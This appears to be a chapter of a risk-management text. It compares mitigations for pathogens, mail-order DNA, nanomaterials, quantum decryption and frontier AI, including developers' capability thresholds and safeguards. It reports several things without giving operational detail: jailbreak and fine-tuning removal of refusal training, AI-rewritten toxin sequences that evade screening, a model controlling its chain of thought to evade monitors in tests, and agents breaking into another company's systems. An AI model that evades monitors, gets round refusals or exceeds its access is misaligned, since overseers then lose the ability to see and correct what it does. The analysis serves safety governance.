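Whether a mitigation suits a technology depends on where it acts between the source of the risk and its consequences, who can apply it, and whether somebody is trying to defeat it. It also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, because a mitigation that works after the event does little against permanent damage. These factors differ a good deal between technologies.

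| Case | Where the mitigation acts | Who can apply it | Can anyone undo the harm? | Is anyone trying to defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pathogens | Between the microbe and people | The laboratory | Often for one infection, not for an epidemic | Rarely |
| Mail-order DNA | Before an attacker has the material | Companies that make DNA | No | Yes |
| Nanomaterials | Between the particles and people | Manufacturers and employers | Often not | No |
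| Quantum decryption | At the encryption, before anyone copies the traffic | Both ends of every link | No | Yes |

### Laboratory pathogens

Biologists rank microbes and laboratories on separate four-point scales, but a group 3 microbe does not automatically belong in a level 3 laboratory. Risk groups rank microbes, from group 1, which is unlikely to make a healthy adult ill, to group 4, which causes severe disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. Biosafety levels rank laboratories, from an ordinary bench at level 1 to sealed suits with their own air supply at level 4.

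The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2020) treats a direct match between a microbe's risk group and the containment it needs as a misconception. The danger also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis belongs to risk group 3, yet a technician who looks for it in a sputum smear runs a fairly low risk and can often work on an open bench in a well-ventilated room. Growing the bacterium in culture produces far more of it, and handling the cultures can throw it into the air, so that work needs much stronger containment. The manual now sets core requirements for every laboratory and adds heightened measures where a local assessment calls for them. The risk group is one input to that assessment.

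Staff can get the procedure wrong, as they did in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Workers in a level 3 laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical, believed that it had killed them all, and sent the samples to level 2 laboratories, where colleagues handled them without respirators. Level 2 precautions would have been adequate for dead bacteria, but dozens of people may have been exposed to live anthrax, though none fell ill. The CDC's own inquiry found that the laboratory had used an unapproved method to kill the bacteria and that a harmless strain would have served for the experiment. Using that strain would have been safe design in Guide 51's sense and would have made the other mistakes unimportant.

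Tailoring still works well here because the laboratory that creates the risk also controls the mitigation, microbes don't deliberately try to defeat containment, and biologists have observed many of these organisms infecting people for over a century. Engineered organisms have no such record, so a laboratory that alters a virus may not know which risk group the result belongs to until it has done the experiment.

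### Mail-order DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a company the sequence it wants, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer announced that they had built an infectious poliovirus from DNA fragments they had bought this way, so people have long known that an attacker could use the service.

The mitigation is synthesis screening. The company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want them. Screening has to act early, before the attacker has anything to release, because an epidemic cannot be undone. It is specific to this technology, and no general security control does the same job.

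If the hospital group listed a deliberately caused epidemic in its register, however, it couldn't apply the best-fitting mitigation itself. Only companies it may never have dealt with could do that, and the group would be left with isolation rooms, protective equipment and staff training. An attacker also needs only one company that doesn't screen. Some of the largest companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on common, voluntary screening rules. In 2024 the US government required recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 called for revising the 2024 rules.

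Attackers can also disguise their orders. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, of MIT, reported ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. Esvelt had an interest in exposing flaws in existing screening systems because he helped to found a rival one, but 36 of the companies did send the DNA. A year later, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its developers issued a patch, the software caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences that the team thought most likely to work.

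A ventilation hood that suits a solvent today will still suit it next year, but a mitigation against an opponent has to be updated as the opponent adapts. Fitting a filter closely to today's list of dangerous sequences gives an attacker a reason to use something that isn't on the list, so the filter's owners have to keep revising it.

### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterial risks are hard to mitigate because the hazards are poorly understood, not because anyone is trying to defeat the mitigation. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation like that from asbestos, but short or tangled ones did not. "Carbon nanotubes" is therefore too broad for a single register entry, because the danger depends on the tubes' length and shape. The result also points to short tubes as a safe design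 for products that would work as well with them.

Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, and the chemical company DuPont published their *Nano Risk Framework* in 2007 to help firms decide what to do before such results were available. A firm describes the material and its use, profiles its properties and likely exposures from manufacture to disposal, evaluates the risks, and chooses how to manage them. It then records its decision, acts on it, and reviews it as evidence arrives. Where data are missing, the firm assumes a reasonable worst case until it has better data. DuPont tried the framework on three materials, including iron particles for cleaning polluted groundwater. It decided not to use the particles on its own sites until it knew more about what they would turn into.

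A coalition of environmental groups and trade unions rejected the framework before its final release, largely because it was voluntary and they feared it would delay regulation. That is a fair complaint about who would apply the framework, but it doesn't apply to the method, which gives a firm a way to act on a risk it can't yet describe.

Control banding, which developed in the drug industry, sorts materials into a few bands of danger and gives each band a standard kind of protection. Samuel Paik, David Zalk and Paul Swuste (2008) built a version for nanoparticles that scores a task from 0 to 100 for severity and again for the probability of exposure. Severity depends on factors such as the particles' shape and solubility, and probability on factors such as dustiness and how often staff do the task. Together, the scores determine which of four measures the method recommends: ordinary ventilation,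 a fume hood, full containment, or a specialist's advice.

An unknown factor gets 75% of its maximum points. A laboratory that knew nothing about a material or a task would therefore score 75 on both scales, and the recommended control would be containment. If one factor then turned out to be as bad as possible, a score would rise above 75 and the recommendation would change to consulting a specialist. Finding that a factor was harmless would lower the score, which gives the laboratory a reason to investigate what it doesn't know.

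Control banding works because it chooses protection by the route through which particles reach people, rather than by material, and a workshop has few such routes. But it can't fill the empty row in the hospital's coverage matrix, which was for an implant whose coating sheds particles into tissue. Control banding would protect the workers who make the coating but not the patient, because ventilation can't remove particles released inside a hip. The surgeon's realistic options are both design changes, either a different coating or a different implant.

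### Quantum decryption

Most encrypted links set up their keys with either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a related problem about points on a curve. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems. In August 2024 NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics.

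The copying that the hospital entry guards against has already begun. The National Security Agency (NSA), in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information". The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple way to work out whether an organisation is late. Let *x* be the number of years for which its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. The organisation is safe only if

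*x* + *y* ≤ *z*.

Suppose the hospital group needs four years to change over and the old encryption will last for 15. Records that must stay secret for up to 11 years are safe. But if the group uses the old encryption today to send a record that must stay secret for 25 years, an attacker who copies it can read it with ten years of secrecy still to run. If the old encryption lasts only eight years, only records that must stay secret for four years or less are safe. Cutting the changeover to one year would raise that limit to seven. The group can't control how long the old encryption lasts, so its main option is to change over faster, along with sending less data that needs long secrecy.

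Organisations have set themselves very different values of *y*. The US and UK authorities aim to complete the move by the start of 2031 (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. Federal auditors found US agencies lagging and warned that this could expose sensitive data (Geller, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*, 2026). A hospital's pace also depends on other people, because both ends of a link have to change and the group can't rewrite the software inside a scanner it bought in 2015.

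In Guide 51's terms, new encryption is a design change, which ought to be the durable kind of mitigation, but it has been less durable than a harmless solvent because people, and now AI systems, try to break every new cipher. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model helped to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no working system used. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The company sees no practical danger to today's security.

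### When the cause changes

The hospital entry lists a quantum computer as its risk source, but a different source appeared in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge signatures that rely on 1024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys themselves, using fewer resources than before. Keys of 1024 bits are old, and those of 2048 bits or more remained secure against the new attacks.

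An owner who fitted the mitigation tightly to this new cause would have replaced the 1024-bit keys with 2048-bit ones. That deals with the November weaknesses at a modest cost, but a large enough quantum computer would break the longer keys too. The fix may also have been out of date within a month. On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA did not name the systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), but Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

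In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, because these rest on different mathematical principles. So the hospital group's mitigation works against a cause that was not listed in its entry. It works because it acts on the encryption itself, which both a quantum computer and an AI-discovered shortcut would have to break. This was partly lucky, because although NIST wanted schemes that would withstand both ordinary and quantum computers, nobody could have promised that AI systems would find their shortcuts in the old mathematics and not in the new.

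Replacing names with codes acts even later, on the consequence. It makes a stolen diagnosis less harmful however the thief got it, whether by quantum computer, mathematical shortcut or stolen password. In general, a mitigation closer to the consequence keeps working through more changes in the cause. But it doesn't prevent the earlier steps, so in this case the theft still happens and the group still has to tell its patients.

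Even a mitigation near the consequence doesn't help if the new cause leads to a different consequence. The DeepMind agents also made it easier to forge signatures, which hospitals rely on to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker with a forged signature could install malicious software on a scanner without decrypting any records. Neither the new encryption on the links nor the codes would prevent that. The group needs a separate entry for forged updates, with its own owner and mitigation. The mitigation is to replace the signature schemes as well.

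### General-purpose AI has no fixed use

The diagnostic AI in the hospital has a specific purpose, so its maker can test it on tumours, state which machines it works with, and warn doctors about the rest. The large language models behind today's chatbots have many uses. In the same minute, a doctor may ask one about a scan, a student may ask it for an essay, and a thief may ask it for help with a break-in. Guide 51 requires designers to identify the intended use, but the designer of such a model can write only "answering questions and doing tasks", which rules out almost nothing.

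The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into levels of risk largely by their "intended purpose". That scheme had no obvious place for a model with thousands of purposes, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models while drafting the law.

NIST avoids the problem in its overlays by fixing the use before it chooses the controls. This is reasonable, and probably the best that an organisation using somebody else's model can do. But it separates knowledge of the use from the power to change the model. The hospital knows that its doctors ask a chatbot about drug doses, but only the developer, which doesn't know this, can retrain the model. In the biosafety case, one laboratory had both the knowledge and the power, which helped a great deal in making tailoring work.

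Safe design also gives less reliable protection in AI than it does with solvents. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which works better for some subjects than others, or train a model to refuse harmful requests. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) gave two reasons why refusal training fails. Training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to be safe, and a cleverly worded request can exploit that conflict. A model also learns skills from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may refuse a request in English but answer the same request in an obscure code. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that such training is also easy to remove, undoing much of it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Developers have improved their methods since, but refusal is still a learned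 habit that an opponent can try to defeat, so it is more like a guard than a harmless solvent.

Some abilities have no harmless version to switch to. A model uses the same skill to find a flaw in a cipher whether it is helping a defender or a thief. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, kept their methods secret, and increased safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. Most of these measures control who can use the ability but leave it in place, because the companies want it. Similarly, developers' capability thresholds tie safeguards to what a model can do rather than what it is for.

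Some of these difficulties are not peculiar to AI. A kitchen knife has no safe design either, because the sharpness that makes it useful also makes it dangerous, and an ordinary computer has no fixed use. Society manages both tolerably well with laws about what people do with them, which is why rules for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, work about as well for AI as for other products. The comparison is less convincing for the worst risks. A knife doesn't give its owner the skills of a surgeon, and one person can do only limited harm with it. Where one misuse could be catastrophic and irreversible, a law that punishes the user afterwards comes too late.

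### In defence of generic mitigations

If close tailoring is slow, fragile and sometimes impossible, an organisation might do better to spend its money on mitigations that suit any technology. NIST makes the economic argument for this when it describes common controls, which an organisation sets up once and shares across many systems. This spreads the cost, and a shared control is often more stable and secure than the same control built separately on each system. A small hospital with one security specialist will probably get more from a well-run login system and tested backups than from a dozen tailored measures that nobody has time to maintain.

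Generic methods are also ready before anyone understands the risk. NIST designed its general framework for managing security risk to be "technology neutral", so that organisations could apply it to any type of information system without modification. An incident team can start work as soon as a new danger appears, whereas people writing a tailored control must first work out what it should do. The AI overlays even depend on generic measures, because NIST assumes that anyone using the overlays already has a security programme and the moderate baseline in place.

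The events of late 2026 strengthen the case. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concluded that the real measure of readiness is agility, not faith in any single algorithm. Agility means that a system's owners can quickly replace one form of encryption with another. It isn't fitted to quantum computers, AI or any particular flaw. A hospital group with an agile system would have a small *y* in Mosca's inequality whatever the value of *z*, and could recover if one of the new standards turned out to be weak.

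Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace ciphers easily, protects data only once someone installs a cipher that works, and choosing that cipher takes specific knowledge. Backups can't make stolen records secret again, and an incident team can't recall a released virus. Generic mitigations work best against harm that people can notice in time and repair, and are weakest when the damage is permanent. Tailored mitigations are most worthwhile for permanent damage, which is the risk in two of the four cases, mail-order DNA and quantum decryption.

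The second premise is therefore too strong. Owners can fit a mitigation to a technology when they know how the harm comes about, the use is reasonably fixed, and the people who know the use can also change the design. Pathogens in a well-run laboratory meet all three conditions. With nanomaterials, owners often don't know how the harm comes about. With general-purpose AI, the use isn't fixed, and the people who know it can't change the design. For risks like these, an accurate register would have "contain it until we know more" in some cells and, in others, a mitigation that only someone other than the owner can apply.

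## Capability thresholds and safeguards in frontier AI

General-purpose AI has no fixed use, so the leading developers tie their safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to adopt such frameworks, and they have published 15 versions between them since 2023. These frameworks are probably the most serious attempt to fit mitigations to a frontier technology, which makes them a good test of the second premise.

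### The conditional form

Under each framework, if a model has a certain ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have matching safeguards in place before going further. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include classifiers (separate AI filters that screen questions and answers), vetting for anyone exempted from the filters, and payments to outsiders who find a way past them.

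This rule needs much less information than an ordinary register entry. The hospital group had to estimate a likelihood and a severity for its quantum entry. A developer setting a threshold settles the severity in advance, by writing thresholds only for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, and leaves the likelihood out. It then needs to know only whether the model can do X, which people can at least try to find out by testing it. This is an advantage when nobody can put a credible figure on the chance of an engineered epidemic. The developer also makes the promise before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it is easier to be strict.

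The likelihood still matters, though. Let *n* be the number of people a year who would try to use a model for an attack, *f* the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and *a* the chance that the model's help is then enough for the attack to succeed. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

*n* × *f* × *a*.

A threshold concerns only *a*, so restricting who can use a model does not change which side of the threshold it is on, even though it can reduce the risk. Suppose that *a* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.1. If 100 people a year would attempt an attack, the model leads to a successful one about once in ten years. If the developer restricts the model to a group in which only one person a year would try, it leads to a successful attack about once in a thousand years.

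The rule also means that if the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must stop development before it has a model that can do X. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

Some thresholds stop work until safeguards are in place, and others only speed up preparations. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and the company responded by testing more often and bringing in mitigations sooner. Because an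 alert disrupts a company's work much less than a halt, staff have less reason to dispute that a model has reached the threshold, but the alert protects nobody until the preparations are finished.

### Three frameworks compared

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework took effect in July 2026. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its framework when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The table compares their entries for three risks.

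| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: threshold | Helping people with basic training to make known weapons; replacing scarce experts in making new ones | High: helping novices to make known weapons. Critical: helping experts to make new ones, or making one without human help | Giving attackers enough help to cause severe harm |
| Biological weapons: safeguard | Filters, vetted access, red teaming and security | High: protection against misuse and theft. Critical: none specified | A safety case before release |
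| Cyberattack: threshold | None | High: automating attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: the same for well-protected ones | Giving attackers enough help to cause severe harm |
| Cyberattack: safeguard | None tied to a threshold | High: protection against misuse and theft. Critical: none specified in the framework | A safety case before release |
| Loss of control: threshold | Models that could carry out sabotage with lasting, catastrophic effects | None as such; two levels for AI that improves AI | Levels for misalignment and AI research |
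| Loss of control: safeguard | Published risk reports, which describe monitoring | High: protection against theft. Critical: none specified | A safety case, including for large internal uses |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

The biology entries are the most alike, but they measure different things. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore meet one company's definition and not the other's. Both companies are right to keep the baseline fixed. If they compared each model with the one before it, a single increase of a tenth in an attacker's chances wouldn't look alarming, but seven such increases would almost double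 them.

For models that could help make new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks that developers will probably need security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic hasn't promised to adopt that level of security itself. Its more modest plan for this threshold is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise governments on how to detect such threats early.

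The entries for loss of control are the weakest. Anthropic lists what developers of models capable of serious sabotage should be able to show, and suggests internal monitoring, limits on what a model can access, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Its own plan is to describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk in its reports. Under Saeri and colleagues' definition, a report is a mitigation only if somebody acts on it, though the monitoring it describes may count as one. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind set two levels for models that might undermine human control. It proposed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning for the lower level, but only "future work" for the higher one.

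In all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. A report must have outside review if it covers a model that could automate AI research and the company removes important information from the public version. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

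Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before a model's broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. In its review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the 2026 changes overall but found the governance section thin and objected to the reliance on internal judgment.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

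OpenAI defined a Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its 2025 framework but did not specify the safeguards. Under the framework, the company was to halt further development until it had specified some. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was at this level.

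OpenAI now had to work out the missing safeguards. It moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's network access, strengthened its encryption, and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Automated monitors began to check everything Astra did with tools, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work they checked.

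On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, and it judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Some of the safeguards were older, because OpenAI had been strengthening its defences since February, when it released its first model at the High level for cyberattacks.

This partly supports the second premise, because engineers did produce safeguards that fit the risk, covering both criminals who misuse the model and a model that attacks something unprompted. But a register is supposed to list the mitigation before the risk arrives. OpenAI specified the mitigation only when the risk was already present in its laboratory, and had to delay parts of the model's development and release while it worked on the safeguards.

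It is also unclear how good the safeguards had to be. In tests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure that an outsider could use to judge whether 91.5% is sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the framework was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance.

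Chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the safeguards, may also become weaker as models improve. The monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, the owner of this entry can't assume that monitoring will work as well on the next model.

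### What the revisions changed

Many of the revisions replaced a precise promise with a looser one, usually because the precise one had proved unworkable. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models that needed them. It dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. The argument is plausible, but the change looked convenient because it came eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model.

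The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Until then, the company had maintained a public commitment, restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy included a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

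Anthropic's old promise had the form "if X, then Y or stop". The new one is closer to "if X and L, then Y or stop". X now means a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. L means that Anthropic has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will have one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether L is true. It can still pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

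The collective action problem is real, and OpenAI had allowed for it a year earlier in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which reserved the company's right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a promise that depends on competitors is weakest when several companies are closely matched, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners. In ISO's terms, a risk owner needs both accountability and authority, but no developer has authority over the industry's total risk. Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge every frontier developer's case for safety.

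The companies have also disagreed about which risks belong in a framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list because, in its view, the risk didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but rejected the idea that this relieves the developer of responsibility. The old Critical threshold, after all, had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to follow less extreme risks.

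Other revisions fixed problems with the threshold itself. Anthropic counts AI research as dangerously automated if AI doubles the rate of progress. The February 2026 wording could have meant either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done, and in April Anthropic chose the first meaning. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

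### Safety margins and the law

Tests can miss an ability that a model has, and a model can improve between tests. A safety margin allows for both by requiring the developer to act before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set a numerical margin in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The company would test its models at least every time effective compute grew fourfold, and the tests were supposed to flag a model while its effective compute was still six times below the dangerous level. A model that only just passed one test would therefore have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, and would still be below the dangerous level by a factor of at least 1.5.

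How long a sixfold margin in effective compute lasts depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold annual growth as an illustration. At that rate, the margin lasts about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years). If AI doubled the pace, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, the margin would last about five months.

It was hard to tell how far a model was from the threshold. In an October 2024 review, still on its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates. Critics object that without a margin, developers will be late to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. The developers' reply, that a precise margin would be made up, is hard to fault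 on the evidence they had.

A workable substitute is to require precautions unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. Anthropic did something similar. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish and too dependent on subjective judgment. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Under a rule like this, a developer with poor tests has to act earlier, which gives it a reason to improve them.

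Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up for the European Commission in 2025, agree to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to decide whether each risk is acceptable before they go ahead. That decision must include a safety margin for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that people may get round. The Code doesn't specify the size of this margin, so each company still has to find a number or argue for something else. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

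California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and apply mitigations. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law lets developers set their own thresholds and does not require a margin. An enforceable commitment is much stronger than a voluntary policy, but enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less.

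Both companies with gaps in the table have responded by writing a second framework. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the new laws, and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The new framework has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which have no threshold of their own in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's framework for California covers cyberattacks, which have no threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new laws and the Code have therefore filled some of the gaps the companies left, but anyone who wants the complete list of a company's risks now has to read two frameworks.

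### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's latest models show how a developer can base safeguards on who the user is as well as on what the model can do. In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that it has vetted. Both are the same underlying model, so a threshold based on ability alone can't distinguish them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model usually answers it. Security teams can apply for access to Mythos, and life scientists for access to advanced biological abilities, through separate verification programmes.

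The filters appear to have little effect on most other work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. However, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of an earlier pair of models, estimated that roughly 5% of a typical user's questions triggered the safeguards. At that rate, the filters would flag about 50,000 of every million questions. If one question in 100,000 were dangerous, at most ten of those flagged would be dangerous. Anthropic has since adjusted the biology filters to reduce false alarms.

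In the earlier formula, the filters reduce *f* for the public, and vetting keeps *n* small for people with fuller access. In 2024 Anthropic called such vetting a "compensating control", a term NIST also uses. A hospital's toxicology laboratory could apply to use the model on poisons, while a stranger asking about poisons would get an answer from a weaker model. Vetting therefore gives the provider a reasonable idea of who is using the model and what for, which general-purpose AI otherwise lacks. Vetting is still a guard in Guide 51's sense, because the ability remains in the model and a thief could steal a vetted account.

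These cyber safeguards exist even though Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. A developer can evidently adopt sensible safeguards without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have less basis for holding it to account if it later drops them.

Vetting customers doesn't address the risk that a model will act against its users' wishes, because this can happen without a malicious customer. OpenAI therefore treats misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate problems. It gives selected defenders wider access to Astra's cyber abilities, and relies on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It needs both training and monitoring inside the company before the model has any customers.

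The same example supports the criticism that these frameworks use capability as a stand-in for risk. Fable and Mythos have the same capability but not the same risk, and a weaker model with no filters could be more dangerous than either. Developers have partly accepted this criticism. Google DeepMind's definition of harmful manipulation includes the additional harm the capability could be expected to cause. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months that consider capabilities, possible attackers and safeguards together, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. This is closer to what a register should record, but developers now have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often the safeguards would fail, which capability thresholds did not require.

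## Estimating how much a mitigation reduces a risk

Capability thresholds let developers avoid estimating likelihoods, but the owner of an ordinary register entry has to estimate them twice, with and without the mitigation. The hospital entry lists the group's estimated exposure to quantum decryption as 0.24 before the new encryption and 0.05 after it. The third premise in the case for pairing is that people can make such estimates accurately enough to tell whether a mitigation works and whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

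### The arithmetic of residual risk

Most registers treat risk as probability times severity, *p* × *s*. If a mitigation cuts the probability by a fraction *u* and the severity by a fraction *v*, the residual risk is

*p*(1 − *u*) × *s*(1 − *v*).

The new encryption lowers the likelihood from 0.3 to 0.1, a cut of two-thirds, and the severity from 0.8 to 0.5, a cut of three-eighths. Multiplying the fractions that remain, one-third and five-eighths, gives 5/24, so the risk falls from 0.24 to 0.05. Adding the two cuts instead would wrongly give a reduction of 104%, more than the whole risk.

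Suppose that a severity of 1 means a loss of $50 million. The group's expected loss then falls from $12 million to $2.5 million, which is a good return on a $2 million project. The estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision. If the encryption lowered the likelihood only from 0.3 to 0.25 and left the severity unchanged, it would still save $2 million, enough to cover its cost.

Now suppose the board has agreed to tolerate a residual risk of up to 0.06. The estimate of 0.05 is just within the limit. But if the true residual likelihood is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the residual risk is 0.075 and the group has to do more. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 10% chance from a 15% chance of something that has never happened, so the estimate can be good enough to justify buying the encryption but too rough to show that encryption is enough.

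### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid this false precision by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side, bands of severity on the other, and a colour or rating in each cell. The simplest matrix has two bands on each scale. A risk is low if both likelihood and severity are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are.

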